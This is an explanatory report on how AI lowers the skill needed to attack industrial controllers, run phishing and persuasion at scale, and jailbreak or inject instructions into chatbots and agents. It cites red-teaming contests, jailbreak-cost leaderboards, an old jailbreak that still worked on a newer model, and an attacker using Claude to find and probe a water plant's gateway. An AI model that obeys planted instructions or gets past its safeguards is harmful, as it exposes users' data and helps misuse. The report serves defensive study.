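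The most common result was a temporary "loss of view", in which operators could no longer see the process on their screens and had to manage it by hand. A victim may also have to pay a specialist to reprogram the controller. The agencies knew of no injuries, but they had seen physical damage. On 9 December 2025, the day the NSA (2025) announced the advisory, US prosecutors accused Cyber Army of Russia Reborn of spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water in several states. They also blamed the group for a November 2024 attack on a Los Angeles meat plant that spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak.

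In a similar case on 7 April 2025, attackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. They had reached its control panel over the internet, probably because of a weak password. An extra 497 litres a second ran out for four hours before anyone noticed. Nothing flooded, because the riverbed can carry about 20,000 litres a second. In August the head of Norway's domestic security service, Beate Gangås, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said that such operations aim to spread fear.

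### Getting in and doing damage

Opening a valve fully is an obvious thing to try when the controls are on the screen. This could cause a flood or only a slightly fuller stream, depending on the valve and the river, and the attackers at Bremanger may not have known much about either.

An attacker who wants to cause lasting damage usually has to know which settings would harm the machinery, how long the harm would take and what the operators would notice first. The attacker also has to defeat safety equipment that works independently of the controller. A relief valve opens at a certain pressure regardless of the software's commands, and a turbine has a separate device that cuts off the steam if the turbine spins too fast. Large chemical plants also have safety systems with their own sensors and controllers, used only to shut the process down when readings become dangerous.

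Even experts have failed at this stage. In 2017, attackers used malicious software known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The US government later linked Triton to a Russian state research institute. The attackers had some luck, because staff had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming. But something in the attack went wrong, the safety system shut the plant down as designed, and the people investigating the shutdown discovered the intruders.

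This barrier is much lower at some sites than at others. A refinery has layers of independent protection, while a village waterworks may have a float switch and one employee who knows where the manual valve is. The ammonia leak in Los Angeles suggests that people can create a hazard without understanding the plant. Hacktivists who cannot predict the effects of their actions are unlikely to carry out a planned disaster, but they may still cause one by accident, especially as the number of attempts grows.

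### Whether AI supplies the missing knowledge

Hacktivists could already get past a factory-default password without AI. The more important issue is whether AI can give them the engineering knowledge they lack, but so far the evidence from real attacks is about finding and reaching equipment.

The best-documented case is a January 2026 intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, which the industrial security company Dragos analysed in *AI in the Breach*. An unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into the utility's office network during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. While mapping the network, Claude found a server that connected the offices to the plant, identified it as a way into the control systems and rated it a valuable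 target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, listed likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

So Claude did supply some expertise, because recognising an industrial gateway among hundreds of office machines used to take someone who had seen one before. Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new industrial capabilities but made industrial systems more visible to people already inside an office network. That seems right for Monterrey, but the attack never reached the stage where knowledge of pumps and pressures would have mattered, so it doesn't show whether Claude had that knowledge.

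By summer, attackers were using AI on the controllers themselves. In the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were targeting Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-written exploit scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working scripts (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The affected models include Siemens's safety controllers (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*), which is worrying because safety controllers are supposed to keep working after an attacker has taken over everything else.

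The attackers had mainly been scouting and testing, which the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* distinguishes from confirmed destructive attacks. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that scouting was the first half of an operation and the second half would take few resources. He may be right about a small pumping station, but at Natanz the second half was the part that needed centrifuge specialists.

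Around the same time, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that officials suspected were Iranian. The attacks fit a campaign whose targets and purpose didn't depend on AI. In July, US agencies had already updated the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) to cover controllers from Siemens and Schneider Electric as well as Rockwell Automation.

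The strongest evidence that AI can work with unfamiliar machinery comes from tests in an isolated industrial lab, which the consulting firm Booz Allen reported in October 2026. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, changed approach when blocked and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. A hacktivist with such an agent would no longer need to know how industrial networks fit together. Moving equipment still falls short of wrecking it, however, and the attackers at Bremanger also moved a valve.

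*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a broader FBI warning issued on 5 December, described largely automated attacks since at least October on organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence".) Many of the attacks used ARTEX, a free tool that plans and carries out intrusions with AI. In a November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

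The December warning mostly concerns intrusions into ordinary networks, rather than attacks on dams and power stations. The activity the FBI described involved login pages, cloud accounts and stolen data, and critical infrastructure includes systems such as an electricity company's payroll. The Monterrey case shows, however, how an intrusion into an ordinary network can lead towards a plant.

The FBI gave no count of victims. A few days earlier, CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, had said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, some at infrastructure organisations. As The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out, CISA didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. It also judged that the tools had made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques.

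AI has removed much of the skill needed to find industrial equipment and send it commands, but nobody has yet documented a novice using AI to cause lasting physical damage. That could change fairly quickly. Engineers often keep plant drawings and operating manuals on the office network, and an AI agent that steals them can also read them. Practice is harder to get. Stuxnet's makers had centrifuges to experiment on, while a novice would have to succeed without rehearsal on a real plant, with worn valves and staff who might notice the attack. A simulation would help only as far as it matched that plant. A lack of practical skill may also hold back novices in biology, since written instructions don't give them laboratory experience.

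### Why the remedy is slow

An owner can take a controller off the public internet and replace its factory password in an afternoon. These steps are among the most useful, and either one would probably have prevented the attack at Aliquippa. But Proctor noted that most people who use these controllers don't know theirs are exposed, because an outside supplier set up the connection.

The underlying weakness will take much longer to remove. Controllers often run for 20 years or more, because nobody has a reason to replace a pump's controller while the pump still works. A plant that operates day and night may be able to install updates only during a planned shutdown, perhaps once a year, and engineers want to test them first because a bad update can stop production. Some manufacturers no longer support their older models. The Siemens warning covered controllers going back to the S7-200, a design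 from the 1990s.

Often there isn't an update to install anyway. In *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, the security company Tenable explains that no single patch exists because there is no single flaw. A controller that obeys a stranger's command is working as designed. Unless the owner replaces it, they have to put a firewall, secure gateway or similar device in front of it to check who is sending commands, and keep that device up to date as well.

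Many owners of industrial control systems are small. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people, which is rarely enough to pay for a security specialist. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from water industry associations that objected partly to the cost. The agency withdrew the requirement that October, about six weeks before the attack on Aliquippa.

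In the meantime, plants depend on people who can run them by hand, as the staff at Aliquippa did. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

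## Fraud and phishing, where the skill was persuasion

Unlike attacking a water plant, which means dealing with unfamiliar equipment, deceiving a person takes only ordinary language. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up a password, sending money or doing something else that helps the attacker. Phishing does this by message, such as an email that seems to come from a bank and links to a copy of its login page. Spear phishing targets a particular person using facts about them, such as their manager's name.

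Social engineering is the closest precedent for plain-language attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, which target a machine instead of a person. Anyone who can write an email has always been able to try it, but doing it well to a chosen victim took talent, because the attacker had to sound like someone the victim trusted and have an answer to every question. It also took time, so even a gifted con artist could keep up only a limited number of conversations at once.

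### Attacks that scale

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out what this shortage of time meant for ordinary people. Some attacks scale, which means they cost about the same however many people they reach. Once an attacker has the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk. Other attacks take effort for each victim, so they reach far fewer people and the attacker has to choose victims worth much more than average.

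That rules out most people, because a small minority holds much of the wealth. Herley wrote that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. This figure must be too low, since household surveys put the share well above 10%, but the argument only requires that most people own less than the average. A nurse with a weak password and €3,000 in the bank was an easy target, but she could go years without meeting a skilled con artist because nobody could make a living by spending days on people like her.

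### Why scammers mention Nigeria

In a classic email scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for fees to release it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley noted that 51% of the scam emails in an online catalogue mentioned Nigeria, although many people already associated the country with scams.

He explained that the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. The worst prospects are people who write back for two weeks and then get suspicious. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so the people who reply are mostly very gullible.

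Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, whom Herley calls viable. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people with whom the scammer starts a conversation, and the false positive rate, fp, is the same share for everyone else. G is the scammer's gain from each victim after costs, and C is the cost of a conversation that yields nothing. The scam makes money if

d × tp × G > (1 − d) × fp × C

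The left side is the average gain per person in the population, and the right side is the average waste. For a scammer who talks to everybody, tp and fp are both 1, and the condition becomes d > C / (G + C).

When viable victims become rarer, scammers find disproportionately fewer of them. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attempt gains nine times what a failed one costs. If the viable share falls from 10% to 1%, a scammer who maximizes profit finds about 1/24 as many victims, because there are only a tenth as many to find and the scammer also has to be choosier about whom to target.

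### When a conversation costs a hundred times less

Suppose 100,000 people would answer a believable message, one in a thousand of them would eventually pay €2,000, and each conversation costs the scammer €20 in labour. The net gain from each person who pays, G, is then €1,980. If the scammer talks to everyone, he gains 100 × €1,980 = €198,000 from those who pay and wastes 99,900 × €20 = €1,998,000 on those who don't, for a loss of €1.8 million. If an AI model can hold the conversations for €0.20 each, he makes a profit of €180,000 instead. The share of people who must pay for him to break even falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

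Now suppose the scammer could instead tell a far-fetched story, which only 30% of the viable people and 1% of the others would answer.

| Story | Conversation costs €20 | Conversation costs €0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Believable (tp = 1, fp = 1) | loss of €1,800,000 | profit of €180,000 |
| Far-fetched (tp = 0.3, fp = 0.01) | profit of €39,420 | profit of €59,794 |

If each conversation costs €20, scammers can profit only by telling the far-fetched story, and they find 30 of the 100 potential victims. At €0.20, they find all 100 with the believable story and earn three times as much as they would with the far-fetched one. The other 70 had been safe only because the believable story was unprofitable at the higher cost.

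Herley also suggested flooding scammers with fake victims, as "scambaiters" already did for fun. In this example, about 2,000 fake conversations would eliminate the human scammer's profit, but it would take 900,000 to eliminate the AI scammer's. Defenders could also use AI to generate these conversations, but someone would have to pay for them.

In practice, scammers have other costs that AI does less to reduce. Herley pointed out that thieves with stolen bank passwords still have to recruit "mules" to pass the money on. More scammers would also compete for the same victims, so the viable share would probably fall.

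### How well AI-written phishing works

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with real recipients, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam reworded to get past filters, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same rates.

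This result is weaker evidence that AI matches human experts than people often take it to be. Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click moved the group's click rate by about four percentage points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the tie doesn't show how the AI compares with an expert who researches every target.

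Researching and writing one phishing email by hand took about 34 minutes, which is worth about $3.10 at the average Russian wage, the rate the researchers used for a low-paid attacker. The AI did the same work for about four cents, cutting the cost nearly eighty-fold. Safeguards were little help, because a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

Better field data came two years later from a German university, where Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of the university's security training for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Starting with only an email address, small open-weight models summarised web search results about each recipient and wrote a personalised message.

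| Email | People reached | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a phishing researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails because it includes some that never arrived.)

The generic AI email did no better than an old template, so AI writing alone didn't help. Personalisation did, though the human researcher was still more than twice as good at it as the AI. But the researcher needed nearly 12 hours to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour each, while the AI's clicks cost about 30 cents each. Herley expected attackers to tailor their efforts only to rich targets, but AI had made it cheap enough to do this for everyone on a staff list.

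The AI's click rate was probably lower than it could have been, because the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, far from the best available, and the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers had the spam filter let their emails through, but when they tested the filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 messages.

Unexpectedly, people with a lot of public information about them clicked less often than people with little. This may be because the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details that make an email convincing, though these people may also have been more careful. Removing personal information from the web may therefore protect people less than the usual advice suggests, at least against models like these.

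Neither experiment measured how many clicks would have led to a theft. Click rates were much higher in 2024, probably in part because the participants had just signed up to receive emails and often got one about a research opportunity.

### AI against professional persuaders

Large frauds usually need a conversation rather than a single click. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters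 moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones. This would help a fraudster, who can invent facts freely, more than an honest campaigner.

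In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Getting people to make these donations is still far from getting them to empty a savings account. The cause was real, the sums were tiny, and the researchers were paying participants to stay in the conversation. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation had disappeared. This fading matters less to a fraudster, who only has to be believed until the payment goes through. In scams that last for months, an AI can write to the victim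 every day.

### What the loss figures say about AI

The FBI's latest annual figures for online crime, covering 2025, are the first to include a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), people reported losses of $20.877 billion in just over a million complaints. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI and accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of all losses.

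The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, and many never report the crime. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, which is reasonable for fraud that involved AI but not for losses that AI caused, because some of those scammers would have succeeded without it.

A larger estimate from the Consumer Federation of America has the same problem. It put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the estimate allows for unreported crime but adds no separate evidence about AI.

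### What training achieved

Organisations have mostly responded to phishing by teaching employees to recognise it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest careful test of this approach, which took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The hospital system randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and sent them ten different fake phishing emails over eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked landed on a training page, while in the fifth they saw only an error message.

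On average, the trained groups had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group. How recently someone had taken the required annual security course made no significant difference. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but about 30% clicked on one about vacation policy, with or without training.

Employees ended more than half of their training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may already be more careful.

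Better training would still leave organizations vulnerable, because an attacker often needs to fool only one employee. If 50 people each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces this to 98.7%.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the lie

Software can help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would be too high for a working inbox.

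BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the German university experiment, advises organisations to assume that attackers will get into some accounts. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what each account can access and requiring more than a password to log in. The common extra step, a six-digit code, still relies on the user not to type it into a fake page. If the user does, the attacker has about half a minute to enter it on the real page, which is enough time for a program to do it.

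Passkeys remove that decision. When someone registers with a website, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys tied to the site's address. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user's device or password manager. At each login, the site sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The browser offers only the passkey that belongs to the address it is visiting, so a copy of the site at a slightly different address gets no usable signature, however convincing it looks. The user also has no password to give away.

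In July 2022 attackers texted a link to a fake login page to at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet company. Three employees typed in their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required physical security keys, which are tied to a site's address. A very similar attack on the communications company Twilio succeeded around the same time.

A passkey protects only the login, so attackers look for someone who can help them bypass it. In September 2023, attackers reportedly phoned the IT help desk of the casino company MGM Resorts and posed as an employee. The breach cost MGM about $100 million.

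Call-back checks are for requests like that one. When someone asks for a payment, new bank details or a password reset, staff call them back on a number already on file before acting, so they don't have to judge whether the request sounds genuine. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong became suspicious of a message about a secret transaction. AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues reassured the employee on a video call, and the employee sent the attackers about $25 million. The employee had checked the request, but through a channel the attackers controlled. Calling the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud.

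Call-backs delay every payment they cover, and a persuasive caller will insist that the payment is too urgent to wait. A call-back rule works only if senior managers accept the delay when the urgent request really is theirs.

Investment scams are harder to stop because the victims log in to their own bank and send money to someone they have decided to trust, and no employer requires a second check. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than before, which gives the bank or a relative time to step in. But some victims, after months of friendly daily messages from the scammer, will still insist on paying.

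## Chatbots and AI agents, which can be attacked in plain language

If an attack on a chatbot or AI agent fails, the attacker can usually try again seconds later in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of the last one. A person who receives a scam email, by contrast, may grow suspicious and phone the bank.

### Why ordinary language is enough

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. The clinic's booking form did not, so the database could run a visitor's text as a command. Programmers have long had a reliable way to prevent this, which is to send the database a command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database uses the text only to fill the blank, so nothing a visitor types can run as a command.

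Language models have no equivalent. Everything a model receives is one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly calculates which token should come next. For the clinic's email agent, the sequence might contain the developer's instructions, then a request from a receptionist, then the text of a patient's email. Markers show where each part starts, and developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat the email only as information. But the model processes all three parts in the same way, and no fixed rule stops a sentence in the email from acting as an instruction. Sometimes the agent needs to follow instructions in an email, such as when the receptionist writes "do what Dr Novak asks in her email".

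Models also learn to refuse requests through training. Developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and its parameters shift until it mostly does so. The resulting tendency to refuse is usually strongest for requests that resemble the training examples. Clever wording doesn't affect a file server, which checks for a person's name on a list before letting them open a document. But it can change a model's response, and there are practically endless ways to word a request.

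*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces jailbreaks to conflicting goals, because developers want a model to satisfy its users but also to turn some of them away. Making a model more cautious also makes it less useful. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is dangerous needs an answer, but a poisoner might ask in the same words.

Many companies therefore add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. These filters are often AI models themselves and also make mistakes, but an attacker has to get past them as well.

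### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit similar weaknesses, but the attacker is in a different position. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the model's maker forbids, such as help with ransomware. The victims are usually other people. The attacker normally needs an account to use a commercial model, and the company can monitor and close that account.

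In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker is an outsider who leaves instructions where the user's agent will read them, and may never have had an account with the AI company. The attacker wants whatever the agent can reach, such as a clinic's inbox. The planted request may not look dangerous, because forwarding an email is normal for an agent. A safeguard that detects questions about weapons does little to stop such a request.

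In 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The flaw, called EchoLeak, could have let an attacker extract a company's data without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no affected customers.

Planted instructions also seem harder to stop. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that its model GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of attacks planted in outside material. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 6,900 direct attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, but only 24 planted ones. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist a near copy of it, but a spammer can easily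 send far more than 24 emails.

### Who succeeds

In an early experiment, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to write a believable fake news story. Half were "novices", who had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the rest were "experts". Everyone could try as often as they liked.

Of the 46 novices, 39 started by asking for the story directly, which never worked. Many then found an approach that worked, and their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated jailbreaks they already knew. But the experts tended to get more detailed answers and succeed more often, while some novices failed every time. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attempts, but this help made no statistically significant difference.

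The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 had weak safeguards by today's standards and a fake news story is a fairly mild request. The experiment showed that beginners could sometimes jailbreak a leading model, but skill helped even then.

A much larger test covered AI agents. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one, participants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

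The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. The researchers also counted success by session, which can include many attempts:

| Goal | Direct attack | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
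| All sessions | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap is widest for prohibited actions, which is bad news for anyone who gives an agent access to a bank account.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules after a single try, and within 100 tries most had broken nearly all of them. Attacks that had beaten the stronger models were especially likely to work on others, so an unskilled attacker could do a lot by reusing a skilled attacker's work.

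These people had chosen to enter a hacking contest, so we can infer little about the general public from their success rate. Success is very uneven even among such people. In a later contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, got a model to break a rule, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 times each. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and lost interest. But Gray Swan had relaunched its contests the month before with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), so they had some reason to keep trying.

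Jailbreaking a current model therefore takes more than the ability to type, but the attacker may not have to supply the skill. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could do the jailbreaking for non-experts, although one of the nine target models, Claude 4 Sonnet, resisted far better than the rest.

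### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for each model, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes on the first model, because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

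This is real progress, but it was seen in two models and on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers often found the same model much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of harmful request. They also found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and the jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Using data from the 2025 competition, the institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

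### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimated what it would cost to jailbreak several leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

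The researchers tested the combinations on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they tested in three rounds. A combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area in the first round, and on 12 of 24 new ones in the second. In the last round, they tested it on all 72 requests in that area and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

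AI graders decided whether each answer gave real help. People checked 600 of the answers and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed nearly a quarter of the successful ones. The counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
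|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Even when 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, so a universal jailbreak may exist that the testing missed by chance. The summary also puts the cost for Grok 4.5's weakest area, cyberattacks, at $24.

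Skill made a large difference. The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses. Someone with no skill could have exploited them for $58 with FAR.AI's toolkit.

That condition matters because specialists built the toolkit, and the $58 leaves out the cost of building it. Timm and colleagues say their prices are better for comparing models than for estimating what a typical attacker would pay. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but work better against strong defences. They also tested chatbots rather than agents, and did not check whether the answers were correct. So the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't mean nobody can jailbreak them. A jailbreak had led to Fable 5's temporary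 withdrawal only a month earlier.

Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold between models released at about the same time is striking. The well-defended models reflect more than a year of work on several layers of protection, including filters and programs that monitor a model's reasoning for signs that it is about to comply with a harmful request. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defending models against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

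### A minimum standard

Companies have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. To address this, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that would require developers to ensure that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types FAR.AI tested can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

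The standard is deliberately low, requiring only defences that companies have described publicly and that several developers already use. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but if a model fails, its developer has left out protection that competitors have. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard, which seems reasonable because it is clearly technically achievable.

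The leaderboard counts only jailbreaks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. A government that adopted a minimum standard would probably want to check both, or it might reward companies for models that refuse harmless requests from chemists.

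### An old jailbreak that still worked

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request that they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged, with a 100% success rate, and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

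A model's refusal of plain requests therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond to someone who has spent a few minutes searching online. Whoever wrote the jailbreak for V3.2 had already done the work of finding it, and after that anyone could use it on both models with almost no effort.

The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter to block the jailbreak. It can't filter or patch copies that people have downloaded. Their owners can leave out the filters and, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

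An attacker refused by one model can try another, so strong safeguards on one model matter less if a less protected model is nearly as capable. The institute estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months. Good safeguards on the leading models therefore give defenders roughly that long to fix software or prepare in other ways.

### Newer models

Safeguards can improve quickly between versions. In August, *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, rated Claude Fable 5 among the most secure models and Grok 4.5 among the least, as FAR.AI did. A later version, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. This suggests that the weakness in Grok 4.5 was fixable, but F5 sells AI security products and uses its own tests, so the ranking doesn't prove that Grok would now do well on FAR.AI's.

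Gray Swan has tested three models from November 2026 for their resistance to attackers who want help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical: success per attempt | Biological: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

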